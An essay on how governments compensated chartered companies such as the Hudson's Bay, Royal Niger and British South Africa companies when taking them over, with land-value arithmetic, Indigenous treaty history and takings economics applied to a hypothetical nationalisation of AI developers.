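Both sides had reasons to avoid going to court. The company might have lost its claim to the Fertile Belt, the only part of the territory that settlers wanted. Canada might have waited years for a judgment, and McDougall had already warned that American settlement was moving towards the border and that the US government was openly looking for territory to buy. A judgment for the company would also have confirmed its title and let it demand a higher price.

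The land grant was a contingent payment whose value depended on future land prices, which suited two sides that disagreed about what prairie land was worth. Cartier and McDougall had argued that the land would bring in nothing once the government had paid for surveys and roads, so by their reckoning Canada gave up little by granting a twentieth of it. To shareholders who expected the land to sell at Minnesota prices, that twentieth was worth more than the cash. The grant also required no money from Canada, when £300,000 was more than a tenth of the Dominion's yearly spending. Granville helped Canada raise the cash by offering a British guarantee for a loan of that amount.

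The company tried to improve the terms anyway. On 12 March its directors asked for one-tenth of the land instead of one-twentieth, free surveys, arbitration of disputes, and Canadian money for the Bishop of Rupert's Land, whose salary the company had promised to pay for ever. Cartier and McDougall answered that they had accepted Granville's proposal very reluctantly and would not recommend a different one. They did give way on some details, allowing the company to wait up to ten years before claiming its share of a township and limiting its payment towards the survey to 8 cents an acre.

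The Company got better terms on the land around its posts. The March agreement allowed it 10 acres at Upper Fort Garry, in what is now the centre of Winnipeg. Privy Council (UK) shows that by July the Governor General had approved a draft that allowed it 500.

The shareholders accepted the agreement on 9 April. Four days later a minister summarised it for the Commons and, according to Hansard, said it would lapse unless Canada agreed within six months. One shareholder, W. H. Stewart, protested that the price was "wholly inadequate" and should have been at least £500,000. He also complained that the chairman had taken the vote by a show of hands after shareholders demanded a ballot. Northcote only acknowledged receipt of the protest.

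Marlborough Express' *The Hudson's Bay Company* (1869) reprints an article from The Economist that called the terms "a very good bargain" for the shareholders, because the company was giving up land that was useful to it only as wilderness and could not have stayed wilderness much longer. The Economist expected the company to end up with ten or twelve million acres. It also reported shareholders' complaint that Canadian taxes on the land would use up the interest on the £300,000. Northcote answered that the settlers would bear most of the tax, and that the company could not escape it in any case, because the British government could lawfully hand the government of the territory to Canada whenever it liked.

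### What the land yielded

The company's twentieth of the Fertile Belt had to be surveyed before it could be sold. Canada divided the prairies into townships of 36 square miles, each with 36 sections of 640 acres, so the company's twentieth of a 23,040-acre township was 1,152 acres. It took one and three-quarter sections (1,120 acres) in most townships and two sections (1,280 acres) in every fifth, which averages exactly 1,152. The company's land was always in sections 8 and 26, so neither the company nor Canada could choose it for its quality.

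The government and the company argued over the total for decades. In 1896 Canada accepted that the Fertile Belt ran to the summit of the Rockies rather than the foothills, which enlarged the company's share. When the fifty years ended in 1920, much of the Belt was still unsurveyed, and in 1924 the two sides fixed the company's twentieth at 6,639,059 acres. In its 1930 report, the Department of the Interior put the company's grants at 7,031,257 acres, which was well short of what The Economist had expected and about 3.5 per cent of all the surveyed land in the three prairie provinces.

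Settlers were slow to arrive. The Canadian Pacific Railway did not fully connect the region until 1885, and a long depression discouraged migration. In roughly the first two decades, to 1894, the company sold land for £641,722, about twice the cash it had received from Canada. Most of the early money came from building lots in Winnipeg, where the company sold 43 lots for $368,800 in February 1882, at the peak of a local bubble. The land around the posts made up only about 0.7 per cent of the company's acreage but accounted for 19.3 per cent of the value of all sales. (Tough's draft mistakenly gives the acreage share as 0.07 per cent.)

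The company could wait for better prices on its farmland because it had not borrowed to buy it. It had no interest to pay and no need to sell in bad years. It asked more per acre than the railways did and lent buyers most of the price, typically taking one-eighth down and the rest in seven yearly instalments at 7 per cent interest. The company benefited from this policy when immigration surged after 1900. Between May 1905 and September 1906 its average price rose from $5.81 to $12.21 an acre. From 1905 to 1922 it paid dividends of 20 to 50 per cent a year, which land sales did much to support.

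Tough adds up the Land Department's accounts for 1873 to 1931:

| Land Department, 1873–1931 | £ |
|---|---|
| Revenue from farmland, town lots, interest and rents | 13,238,754 |
| Local taxes | 4,562,563 |
| Other costs | 1,107,056 |
| Surplus | 7,569,135 |

At the end of that period the company still held 2,381,364 acres, or 33.9 per cent of the grant.

The taxes were much heavier than the shareholders had feared in 1869. They averaged about £77,000 a year, while £300,000 invested at 5 per cent would have earned £15,000. Northcote's assurance that the settlers would pay them was too optimistic, because the company owed tax on land it was holding back for a better price. About a third of the revenue from the land went to local governments as taxes, which helped pay for the schools and roads that made the rest of the land saleable.

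### What the payment was worth in 1870

The surplus of £7.6 million exceeded both the £5 million that shareholders had hoped for and the £106,431 that Canada thought the territory was worth, but the shareholders of 1870 had to wait for it, and most of them died before the best years. The surplus therefore has to be discounted for the delay before it can be compared with a cash payment in 1870.

This estimate treats the whole surplus as if it had arrived in 1912, 42 years after the transfer, which is a plausible central date given how much of it came in after 1900. At 5 per cent interest, £1 invested in 1870 would have grown to £7.76 by 1912, so the surplus was worth £7,569,135 ÷ 7.76, or about £975,000, in 1870. With the £300,000 in cash, the total is roughly £1.28 million.

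The figure is sensitive to both the central date and the interest rate. With a central date of 1905 the land surplus is worth about £1.37 million, and with 1919 about £690,000. At 4 per cent interest from 1912 it is worth £1.46 million, but at 7 per cent, the rate the company charged its own buyers, it is worth only £440,000. A high rate is easy to defend, because nobody in 1870 could be sure that the settlers would come. The land still unsold in 1931 makes little difference, because even at the average price of the previous decades, $11.44 an acre, it would have added less than £300,000 to the value in 1870, before any taxes or selling costs.

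Whether the investors of 1863 got their money back therefore depends on the return they required. They had paid about £606,000 for the territory, if we accept the company's own valuation of its other assets. To earn 5 per cent a year, they needed £853,000 by 1870, and the settlement was worth a good deal more than that. To earn 7 per cent, they needed £974,000, but the settlement discounted at that rate was worth only about £740,000. These values of the settlement use the prices that land eventually fetched, which the shareholders who voted in April 1869 could not know. Stewart's demand for £500,000 in cash was more reasonable than the surplus of £7.6 million makes it look, and it might have been the better deal for an elderly shareholder with no heirs.

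For Canada, the bargain meant giving up a twentieth of land it had no way to sell in 1870, and local governments later collected £4.6 million in tax on that twentieth. If Canada had paid the land's discounted value in cash instead, it would have had to borrow nearly £1 million more, with no certainty that revenue from the prairies would ever cover the debt. By paying in land, it left the company's shareholders to bear most of that risk.

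### The people who were not asked

Canada, the company and the British government negotiated entirely in London, without the people who lived in the territory. By Canada's own estimate, the Red River Settlement alone had between 12,000 and 15,000 inhabitants, and the First Nations of the plains had never ceded their land.

The negotiators knew that this left a claim outstanding. Under the last condition of the Deed of Surrender of 19 November 1869, reproduced in Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory*, Canada would deal with "any claims of Indians to compensation for lands required for purposes of settlement", and the company would have no responsibility for them.

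Between 1871 and 1877 Canada made seven treaties covering the Fertile Belt and neighbouring country, and most of the money it promised was to be paid to each person every year, for ever. In 1879 these annuities came to $197,546, or about £40,000. At 5 per cent, payments of that size for ever are worth roughly £800,000, more than two and a half times the cash the company received. If the company had had to settle the claims covered by these treaties before it could sell, it would have had much less to pass on to its shareholders.

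The Métis of Red River, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, acted first, turning back Canadian surveyors in the autumn of 1869 and then forming a provisional government. Their assembly drew up a list of rights demanding, among other things, that the company's bargain with Canada never prejudice the rights of the North-West. According to the historian A. S. Morton, the resistance delayed the transfer by nearly seven months. The transfer took effect on 15 July 1870. Canada owed interest on the £300,000 only from the day the Queen accepted the surrender, so the delay cost the company about £8,750, or seven months' interest at 5 per cent.

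The Métis resisted and won concessions that nobody had offered them in London. The Manitoba Act of 1870 created a province at Red River and promised the Métis 1.4 million acres. Speculators ended up with most of that land by buying the certificates that entitled Métis families to it.

First Nations leaders challenged the sale. In 1871 the Cree chief Sweetgrass told the lieutenant-governor in a petition that his people had heard their lands were sold and did not like it, because nobody had a right to sell the land. At Fort Qu'Appelle in September 1874, Cree and Saulteaux leaders would not begin treaty talks until the meeting moved away from the company's post. The Saulteaux negotiator Otakaonan said that the company had stolen "the earth, trees, grass, stones, all that I see with my eyes". Chief Pasqua pointed to a company officer, mentioned the £300,000 and said, "We want that money."

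Alexander Morris, the Crown's chief negotiator, replied that the payment was for the company's trading rights, not for the land. This was untrue, or at best half true. In the deed that the Department of Justice Canada reproduces, the company surrendered its powers of government and "all the lands and territories within Rupert's Land", except for what it was to keep. Morris's answer may have helped get the treaty signed, but it meant the leaders agreed to it based on a false account of what Canada had already bought.

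A more defensible version of his argument would be that Canada bought only whatever interest the company had, and that the Indigenous claims survived until the treaties dealt with them. The Canadian Parliament had promised in 1867 to settle those claims on "equitable principles". But by the time of the first treaty, Canada had already promised the company a twentieth of the land under discussion. Indigenous scholars such as Sharon Venne and Adam Gaudry treat the sale as a central event in the dispossession of the prairie peoples, which is much closer to Otakaonan and Pasqua's view.

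By 1913 surveyors had laid out about 3.07 million acres of reserves under the seven treaties, less than half of what the company received across the same country. In 1930 reserves made up 2.6 per cent of Manitoba and the company's grants 6.1 per cent. The land also differed in quality. In the early 1870s the company's surveyors inspected about 51,000 acres of its Manitoba land and rated 88 per cent of it in the two best classes. Brokenhead Ojibway Nation, northeast of Winnipeg, received a reserve that a former treaty commissioner described as "very swampy". At 160 acres for a family of five, its 439 members should have had about 14,000 acres, but they received 10,920 in the first survey.

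Part of the gap came from how the land owed under each settlement was calculated. The company's share was a fixed fraction of the land, written into an order that became part of Canada's constitution. When a reserve took in one of the company's numbered sections, the government gave the company equivalent land elsewhere. A First Nation's share depended on how many members the government counted when it surveyed the reserve, often years after the treaty. Between the treaty and the survey, the bison herds disappeared and the government withheld food from starving people to save money. The historian Robert Innes found that officials based the reserve of his own community, Cowessess First Nation, on a population of 480 in 1882, probably less than half its number at the time of the 1874 treaty.

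## Why did other chartered companies receive so much more or less?

The terms for buying out chartered companies varied widely, and neither the East India annuity nor the Hudson's Bay land grant became the standard. The Dutch state took over its own East India Company in the 1790s, along with debts the company could not pay. A century later, Britain bought out three companies in Africa within thirty years. The East Africa company got a lump sum that fell short of its costs, while the Niger company got its spending back with interest. The South Africa company lost its claim to the land it governed but won the right to recover what it had spent on governing.

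### The Dutch East India Company

Dutch merchants founded the Dutch East India Company (VOC) in 1602 with their government's encouragement. Koot (2017), in *The VOC, the Dutch East India Company, 1602-1799*, describes it as the largest multinational corporation of its period, with more than 1,500 ships over its lifetime. By the mid-1790s it was virtually bankrupt, and Britain was taking over more than half of the Dutch territories in the East.

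The government took control of the Dutch East India Company on 1 March 1796 by replacing its directors with a committee of 21 nominees, but left the charter in force. It closed the company in 1799. According to *Rise and Fall Of Dutch East India Company*, an online chronology by Dutch in Kerala, the Batavian Republic, as the Dutch state was then called, took over the company's possessions and debts.

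When the state takes over a company's debts, the payment goes to the lenders. Suppose a company owes 100 guilders and its property is worth 60. If it closes, the lenders lose 40 and the shareholders get nothing. If the state takes the property and repays the debts in full, taxpayers cover the 40 and the shareholders still get nothing. It is unclear whether the Dutch shareholders received anything for their 6.4 million guilders of capital. After 1796 they no longer had directors of their own to bargain for them.

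### The Imperial British East Africa Company

The East Africa company leased a ten-mile strip of coast from the Sultan of Zanzibar and governed the territory inland under a royal charter and treaties. It had also moved into Uganda, which it could not afford to hold. When the press criticised its decision to withdraw, MacDermott replied in June 1892, blaming the lack of government support and writing that a private company could not afford the cost of governing. Supporters had subscribed £26,000 to keep the company in Uganda for another year, but the year cost more than that.

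Sir Edward Grey, the junior foreign minister, told the Commons in August 1894 that the company had first asked for about £300,000 (Hansard). The government thought this too much and made no formal counter-offer. Grey added that if the two sides could not agree, the government would have to consider the company's position under its charter and the duties the charter involved. This was close to a threat, because the company couldn't afford those duties.

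In March 1895 the shareholders accepted £250,000 and gave up the charter and nearly all the company's property. The Spectator thought the government had used its legal powers "with some roughness and want of generosity", probably because it feared setting an expensive precedent for other companies. The directors protested that they had spent the company's money at the government's request, and that Britain had gained its protectorate over Uganda as a result.

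Grey answered this argument in June, when he asked the Commons to approve the British share of the payment. According to Hansard, he accepted that the company had opened the way to the lakes and worked to suppress the slave trade, and so deserved some compensation. But he denied that the government had ever agreed to carry all the risk while the company stood to take all the profit. He therefore refused to cover everything it had spent.

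Zanzibar paid £200,000 of the price to recover the coastal lease and related assets, and Britain paid £50,000 for the company's work and rights inland. Britain then took over the coast and agreed to pay the Sultan £17,000 a year, made up of £11,000 in rent and 3 per cent interest on the £200,000. The coast already produced £15,000 a year in customs, so traders there would cover most of the annual cost.

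Critics thought even this was generous. Henry Labouchere, a Liberal MP, objected to paying £200,000 for a lease that the company had obtained for nothing and could not run at a profit. Sir William Harcourt, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had opposed the occupation of Uganda and thought the company had gone there "most imprudently, without sufficient resources". But he told the House that the coast was unquestionably profitable. If he was right, the company was giving up a sound business on the coast because it had overreached inland.

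Sir Charles Dilke, another Liberal, wanted to delay the payment until Britain had settled a French claim for damage to Catholic missions in Uganda during the company's rule. According to Hansard, Harcourt had already told him in April that the settlement could not include the claim because Britain was still discussing it with France. The company therefore got its £250,000 with no deduction for damage it might have caused.

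### The Royal Niger Company

The Niger company was in much better condition. It had paid its shareholders 6 per cent every year since receiving its charter in 1886. In 1899 Sir Michael Hicks Beach, by then Chancellor, asked the Commons for £865,000 to take over its powers and much of its property. Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Consolidated Fund* gives his breakdown of the sum.

| Purpose of the payment | £ |
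|---|---|
| Redeeming a debt charged on the territory's customs | 300,000 |
| Repaying the company's spending on government and development | 300,000 |
| Land, mineral rights and disruption to trade | 150,000 |
| Buildings, boats, stores and war material | 115,000 |
| Total | 865,000 |

The £300,000 for the debt went to whoever held it, which left £565,000 for the company. The company had spent heavily on treaties with African rulers before it received its charter, and the government had let it recover the money by issuing £250,000 of 5 per cent stock, repayable in 1938, or earlier at a premium of 20 per cent. Repaying the stock early for £300,000 was a reasonable bargain for the Treasury, because the remaining interest and principal were worth about £364,000 at 3 per cent, the rate Britain had agreed to pay the Sultan of Zanzibar.

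The second £300,000 covered the same kind of spending that Grey had refused to repay in full four years earlier. The Niger company had used trading profits to govern and develop the territory when customs revenue fell short. Hicks Beach argued that the company had expected to stay permanently and would now lose the benefit of what it had built. The Foreign Office had received the company's administrative accounts every year and was satisfied with the claim, which included interest at about 2 per cent.

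The government paid £150,000 for mineral rights over a large area and about 320,000 acres of land along the banks of the Niger, most of which the company had bought with its own money. Even if none of the payment was for the minerals or the disruption to trade, the land sold for less than ten shillings an acre. The company was also to receive half of any royalties on minerals from a defined part of Northern Nigeria for 99 years. Hicks Beach did not want to exaggerate the value of these minerals, because nobody had yet worked them successfully.

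The royalty clause was harder to apply than a cash payment. The company's governor, Sir George Goldie, insisted that the government could not sell mining concessions for lump sums, because that would leave no royalties to share. Officials later had to get legal advice on whether "royalty" included a tax on mining profits and whether the government could deduct its own expenses before paying the company its half.

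John Dillon, an Irish MP, wanted to cut the total to £400,000. Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill* reports his argument that investors had paid only £160,000 in cash for the company's shares and that it had issued the rest without cash payment. On his figures, the £565,000 was about three and a half times what investors had put in. This makes Hicks Beach's appeal to the shareholders' risk less persuasive, because he had spoken as if they had risked £500,000. It does not prove that the company was overpaid, since the company had also put years of trading profits into the territory.

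Parliament approved the full sum. The Treasury borrowed £820,000 over thirty years and took the remaining £45,000 from that year's revenue. Hicks Beach expected the Nigerian territories to repay it all eventually. In 1904 his successor Austen Chamberlain told the Commons that repayment had not begun because Northern Nigeria still could not cover its own administrative costs (Hansard, 1904). British taxpayers bore the cost in the meantime.

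### The British South Africa Company

Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company received its charter in 1889 and governed Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. The charter allowed the Crown to end the company's governing powers after 25 years, and again every ten years. In April 1914, as the first term was running out, the colony's Legislative Council resolved that the company did not own the land it had not yet granted. The British government referred the dispute to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council.

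Lawyers appeared for the company, the settlers' elected representatives, the African inhabitants and the Crown. Lord Sumner delivered the judges' conclusions in July 1918, and the Privy Council's *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919) prints them in full.

The company relied partly on an 1891 document in which Lobengula, king of the Matabele, let a German financier named Lippert lay out and lease land. The company had bought Lippert's rights. The judges thought the document was worthless as a title to the land. It would have made a stranger from Johannesburg the owner of the whole kingdom, including the gardens and pastures of the people who lived there.

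The company also pointed to its long occupation of the country. It had defeated Lobengula in 1893, granted land in its own name and set the prices, all without objection from the Crown. Sumner answered that a British company conquers territory on behalf of the Crown. The Crown had never formally annexed the country, but its orders of 1894 and 1898 showed that it meant to control the land. The company had sold land as the Crown's administrator, so the sales did not make it the owner.

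That left the money the company had spent from its own funds to cover its administration's losses, which had begun at the outset. Sumner compared the Crown to a landowner who employs an agent to develop an estate. An agent who has to spend his own money on the work can normally expect the owner to repay him unless they have agreed otherwise. The judges found no such agreement. They reasoned that the company had not asked for a fee because it hoped to profit from the minerals, but they saw no evidence that its shareholders had also agreed to pay for governing the country.

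While the company governed, it could repay itself from land sales. If the Crown ended the company's rule, the Crown had to make sure the company recovered the rest, either from later land sales or from public funds. The judges limited this right to "necessary and proper expenditure" and left others to determine the amount. Sumner remarked that a single sentence in 1894 could have prevented the dispute.

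Under this ruling, the proceeds of land sales belonged to the Crown, but the Crown owed the company for its losses from governing. Each justified loss therefore increased the payment, whereas a buyer would normally pay less for a business that loses money every year. The formula also gave the company a reason to classify as many of its costs as possible as costs of government, so the claim needed a careful audit.

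The African inhabitants got nothing from the ruling. Sumner suggested they might not have known they had a case, and he concluded that the Crown's measures would have taken away anything like private property they had held in the land.

In July 1919 the government appointed a commission under Lord Cave to examine the company's claim (Hansard (1919)). The two sides reached a final agreement on 29 September 1923. The cash payment is usually given as £3.75 million. The company also kept its mineral rights, which came from a separate concession that Lobengula had granted to Charles Rudd in 1888. The judges had accepted those rights as private property because the Crown had always recognised them.

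### The six settlements compared

| Company | What it gave up | Financial condition | Who decided the claim | What the owners got | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India, 1796–1799 | All its possessions | Virtually bankrupt | The Dutch government | Unclear; the state took over the debts | The Dutch state |
| East India, 1833–1874 | Its trade and commercial property, and later the government of India | Large assets, falling trade profits | Ministers and shareholders, then Parliament | £630,000 a year for forty years, then £12 million | Indian revenue, helped by the surrendered assets |
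| Hudson's Bay, 1869–1870 | Its governing powers and most of its land claim | Solvent | The Colonial Secretary, who set terms both sides accepted | £300,000 and about 7 million acres | Canada |
| East Africa, 1895 | Its coastal lease, inland powers and most property | Short of money | Ministers, with Parliament voting Britain's share | £250,000 | Zanzibar and Britain, with coastal customs covering most of Britain's yearly payments to the Sultan |
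| Royal Niger, 1899–1900 | Its governing powers, land, minerals and some equipment | Paying 6 per cent a year | Ministers, then Parliament | £565,000 and half of certain mineral royalties for 99 years | Britain, which hoped to recover it from Nigeria |
| South Africa, 1918–1923 | Its governing powers and its claim to unsold land | Able to cover yearly losses on government | The Privy Council, then a commission and ministers | Usually given as £3.75 million, plus the mineral rights it kept | The Crown, which could draw on land sales |

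The cash figures are not directly comparable, because the companies differed greatly in size and the payments covered different things. For example, the £3.75 million paid in Rhodesia was mostly for past spending, while the East India annuity replaced future dividends.

### Solvency, title and urgency

The companies in the worst financial trouble did worst. The Dutch shareholders may have received nothing, and the East Africa shareholders lost part of what they had spent, while the profitable Niger company recovered its spending and more. But the South Africa company lost money on governing every year and still had a large claim. Unlike the East Africa company, it could keep going through the nine years of argument between the resolution of 1914 and the agreement of 1923. The East Africa shareholders were in a hurry. In May 1895 an MP who described them as "seriously impoverished" was already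 asking when the government would complete the transfer (Hansard).

A company in trouble may also have less to sell, so it could receive less even if its weakness did not affect the bargaining. The East Africa company got five-sixths of its first recorded demand, a larger share than the Hudson's Bay Company got in cash, but it may have set that demand low because it knew its position was weak.

The strength of a company's legal title helps to explain differences within a single settlement. Grey accepted that the East Africa company had a claim because it held a valuable lease from the Sultan. The company received £200,000 for the lease and related assets, and £50,000 for its work and powers across a much larger territory inland. The company in Rhodesia kept the minerals, for which it had a concession that the Crown recognised, but lost the land, for which it had no such concession.

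Legal title is less useful for explaining how much each company received in total. The British South Africa Company based its cash claim on money it had spent, and the Royal Niger Company received twice as much for its past spending as for its land, minerals and disrupted trade combined. The Hudson's Bay Company got millions of acres without having to prove its title in court.

How much a company received therefore depended largely on whether the state accepted that the company had been spending money on the state's behalf. Grey rejected that idea in 1895, Hicks Beach largely accepted it in 1899, and in 1918 the judges made it the basis of the South Africa company's claim. The East Africa directors had made much the same argument, but to ministers and a House of Commons that The Spectator called hostile. The Niger company had the advantage of annual accounts that the Foreign Office had already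 seen. It also dealt with a different government, led by Lord Salisbury, who had supported the East Africa company when last in office.

Urgency does not seem to have raised the price much. Britain needed the East Africa company's territory to reach Uganda and was planning a railway across it, yet it paid the company less than the company had spent. In Nigeria, rivalry with France had brought Britain close to war, and Hicks Beach gave that rivalry as the main reason for the takeover. But *Europe and Africa*, an older history, dates Salisbury's request to the Treasury to 15 June 1899, after Britain and France had settled their differences by treaty. The company and the government agreed terms fifteen days later. The danger of war better explains Britain's wish to govern the Niger directly than the large sum it paid after the danger had passed.

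Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. The closest comparison is between the East Africa and Niger companies, which Britain bought out four years apart. But the Niger company was richer, had bought more of its land, kept accounts the government trusted and faced a friendlier ministry. Any of these could account for its better terms. A convincing test would need two companies that differed in only one of these respects, and every pair here differs in several.

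The surviving records also make compensation look more normal than it may have been. As Grey told MPs in 1894, a government that paid a company had to ask the Commons for the money, so each such British payment left speeches, accounts and objections. A company that collapsed or gave up its charter for nothing needed no such vote, and its shareholders' losses are much harder to trace.

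## Should investors be paid for a takeover they could foresee?

Many shareholders in the chartered companies had some warning that the state might take over. The British South Africa Company's charter, which anyone buying the shares could read, allowed the Crown to end the company's rule after 25 years. Investors in AI developers have had warnings too, including the published proposal to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic.

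Legal scholars and economists have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly using roads and private land as examples. They ask how a compensation rule would change what investors build and what governments take. The answer depends a good deal on what happens to the property after the takeover.

### The cost of leaving losses unpaid

In 1967 the legal scholar Frank Michelman proposed comparing two costs. Settlement costs are the time, effort and money needed to agree on compensation, both for the present claimants and for others with similar claims. Demoralization costs are the harm done by refusing to pay, including the distress of the losers and their sympathisers, and the work and investment that people hold back because they fear the same treatment. In Miceli and Segerson's summary (*Regulatory Takings*, 2011), the government should pay if settlement costs are lower than demoralization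 costs, and not otherwise. Michelman thought the government should drop the measure if each of these costs exceeded its benefits.

Michelman assumed that people find a deliberate loss more discouraging than an accident of the same size, because it suggests that a majority can pick them out and exploit them. The claim to compensation is therefore strongest when a large loss falls on a few people and is easy to measure. The takeover of an AI developer would clearly be deliberate, and the loss would be large and concentrated. The loss would be harder to measure, but even a long dispute over the price would probably cost little compared with the company's value. His test therefore favours payment, unless the investors' knowledge of the risk changes the result.

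### When full payment leads to waste

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) concluded in *The Taking of Land* that if the government's decision to take land does not depend on what the owner has built there, paying nothing leads owners to build the right amount, and full compensation leads them to build too much.

To see why, take an investment of 100 that will return 150, with a 40 per cent chance that the state takes over first. If the takeover destroys the asset, as when a road crew demolishes a new building, the expected return to society is 0.6 × 150 = 90. Nobody should spend 100 to produce 90. But an owner who will receive 150 from the government whenever the project fails to pay him 150 will go ahead. (The public benefit of the road doesn't affect the comparison, because it is the same whether or not the owner builds.)

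The result changes if the state can keep using the asset. Society then gets 150 whoever owns it, so the investment is worth making. Without compensation, the owner still expects only 90 and refuses to invest.

| | Takeover destroys the asset | State goes on using the asset |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return to society | 90 | 150 |
| Owner's expected return without compensation | 90 | 90 |
| Owner's expected return with full compensation | 150 | 150 |
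| Rule that leads to the right decision | No compensation | Full compensation |

Shapiro's *Takings and Givings* (2012) gives a landowner's version of the first case. A project earns 9 per cent when the interest rate is 8 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that a highway will destroy it. Shapiro puts the expected return at 7.2 per cent, which leaves out the lost capital. He assumes that nothing survives, so an owner who invests $100 can expect only $87.20 back, which makes the project much worse than he suggests.

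The government can avoid this waste and still pay the owner. Miceli and Segerson show that, in the simplest model, any payment works if it stays the same however much the owner spends. Suppose the owner in the first case will get 50 after a takeover whether or not he invests. His expected payment is 20 either way, so it gives him no reason to spend 100 on something worth 90.

Neither simple rule works well if the owner can influence the government's decision. An owner who expects to be underpaid may build more so that the land becomes too valuable to take, or may use up the property early. Miceli and Segerson cite a study by Lueck and Michael, who found that American landowners were more likely to harvest timber early if it stood near colonies of an endangered woodpecker. Cutting the trees reduced the chance that the land would become protected habitat.

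An AI developer that expected a takeover without compensation would have similar reasons to release a powerful model early, move assets abroad or understate what the model could do. The US government's arrangements for testing models are voluntary, and developers would be less willing to cooperate if a worrying result could lead to a takeover that left their shareholders with nothing.

### Which case fits an AI developer?

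Data centres mostly fit the second case. The state could keep using the buildings, power connections and chips, or sell them to another company. The data centres would lose value as newer chips arrived, but that would happen under private ownership too. Paying owners the full current value would therefore encourage investment that remains useful after a takeover.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are files that a government could copy and run. If it took over a developer to use its models in public services or defence, the weights would keep most of their value, at least until better models replaced them. A takeover to shut down a dangerous model would deliberately destroy that value, and promising investors full payment in that case would encourage them to finance models that should never be run.

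Staff fit neither case neatly, because a government can buy a company but cannot make its researchers stay. If they left, the state would lose their experience of working as a team, although most of their skills would be useful to other employers. Researchers can also leave a private company, so the share price should already reflect the risk of some departures, but it may not reflect the risk that many would refuse to work for the government.

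A single purchase would therefore combine assets that call for different treatment. Miceli and Segerson describe a rule proposed by the economist Benjamin Hermalin that handles this by paying owners what the property is worth in public use. In the worked example, an owner whose building is demolished gets the value of the road. That value is the same whether or not he built, so the payment gives him no reason to build. If the state can keep using the asset, he gets 150. But the rule could be very expensive for AI, because the state might value a model's military uses at far more than any private buyer would pay.

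### Pricing the risk in advance

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, treats a change of government policy as an ordinary business risk, like the risk that a competitor invents something better, for which investors do not expect the state to repay them. He argues that markets usually handle political risk better than government relief does. *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, reports that prominent scholars have gone further, arguing that the government should not have to pay for taken property at all.

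In *Transition Policy* (2003), Kaplow uses floods to explain the argument. People should build less where floods are likely, but they will build too much if the government covers their losses. Private insurance does not have this effect when the premium reflects the risk. In the worked example, a fair premium for cover of 150 would be 60 (40 per cent of 150). An insured owner would be sure of 150, but subtracting the premium leaves 90 on an outlay of 100, so he would not invest.

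The argument works only if the takeover destroys the asset. If the state keeps using it, the same premium leaves the owner with 90, so he turns down an investment that would return 150 to society. Insurance can spread the loss, but it cannot give the owner the value that has passed to the government. Kaplow limits his conclusion about takings to cases where existing assets are destroyed, and notes that the analysis differs when private investment adds to the public use.

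Investors may be unable to insure against a takeover. Masur and Nash (2010) conclude that private markets cannot provide enough cover against legal change because insurers cannot price the risk. A takeover of an AI developer would be especially hard to price, since there are few comparable events and one decision could affect several insured companies at once. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, Kaplow uses a formal model to argue that relief is inefficient even when private insurance works imperfectly. Kaplow thus answers people who find insurance too generous or too limited, but his argument does not help an owner whose asset still produces value for the state.

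Shareholders can also protect themselves by holding small stakes in many companies. A pension fund with 1 per cent of its money in AI developers could absorb the loss of that whole investment, but a founder or employee with nearly everything in one company could not absorb losing theirs.

### Does the share price already include the loss?

Michelman gave the best-known version of the argument from foresight. In his example, someone buys scenic land beside a highway while the public is debating a ban on building there, and the price is low because of the possible ban. If the ban comes, the buyer has a weak claim to compensation because he got what he paid for, much like the holder of a losing lottery ticket.

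In the worked example, shares worth 150 without a takeover would sell for 90 if everyone expected a 40 per cent chance of an unpaid one. Paying the buyer 150 after a takeover would give him a windfall of 60. But several scholars, Miceli and Segerson report, have replied that the loss fell on whoever owned the shares when the threat appeared. The later buyer's foresight may be a reason not to compensate him, but the earlier owner still lost 60 by selling at 90.

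The argument from foresight is also circular, because the share price depends on whether investors expect compensation. If they expect the state to pay in full, the shares sell for 150 despite the risk of a takeover, and a buyer loses money if the state does not pay. Kaplow finds this circularity in arguments from investors' expectations both for and against compensation. Investors in the United States know that the Constitution requires just compensation for a taking, so they could foresee a takeover without expecting it to go uncompensated. The buyers of the Hudson's Bay Company in 1863 even paid extra because they expected its land to be opened to settlers.

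A government could abuse the argument too. Michelman described an official who wanted cheap land for a future road and spent ten years discouraging owners from building by reminding them of his plans, without offering to buy. If a warning were enough to cancel compensation, a president could lower the price of an AI company by repeatedly threatening to seize it.

### What the next investor would learn

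The standard argument for paying is that if a state takes without paying once, later investment will be scarce or expensive. Kaplow accepts much of this argument. In theory, a government could seize all capital once and raise a great deal of money without discouraging investment, if investors believed its promise never to do it again. He doubts that they would. Foreign investors avoid countries where they fear expropriation, and wealthy residents of those countries try to move their assets abroad.

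Refusing compensation can be costly even if another seizure is unlikely. An investor who sees no risk will put 100 into any project that returns more than 100. If the investor sees a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, the project must return at least 111 when it succeeds (100 ÷ 0.9), and at a 40 per cent chance it must return 167. If an unpaid takeover of one AI developer frightened investors in chips, power stations or medicines, the extra returns they demanded could cost the country more than compensating the developer's investors would have.

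How widely investors came to fear seizure would depend on whether the government could convince them that the case was special. Kaplow distinguishes seizing dangerous assets, which usefully discourages people from acquiring them, from seizing capital in general. A government that shut down one unsafe model under a rule announced beforehand might do little harm to other industries. A government that took over a profitable company and kept running it would find it harder to argue that it had seized the company because it was dangerous.

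Paying might also make the government more careful. Blume and colleagues allow that extra compensation may be needed when officials suffer from "fiscal illusion", counting only the costs in their own budget. Kaplow replies that officials don't personally receive a project's benefits either, and that paying the losers can lead to more takings by reducing opposition. He found limited evidence. A 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod found that federal highway money tended to shift towards states that required less compensation, which suggests that having to pay does reduce takings.

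He is more cautious in 2003 than readers of his 1986 article might expect. He says the arguments on takings conflict, and that fear of abuse is strongest when the state singles out one person or a small group. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so this concern applies to them more than to most businesses.

### Paying the slave owners

Economic arguments about incentives leave out an older objection to compensation, that some expectations of profit deserve no protection. Society owes a thief nothing for making him return stolen goods, even if he expected to keep them. If a privilege was unjust from the start, the people it harmed, rather than its holders, have a claim to compensation.

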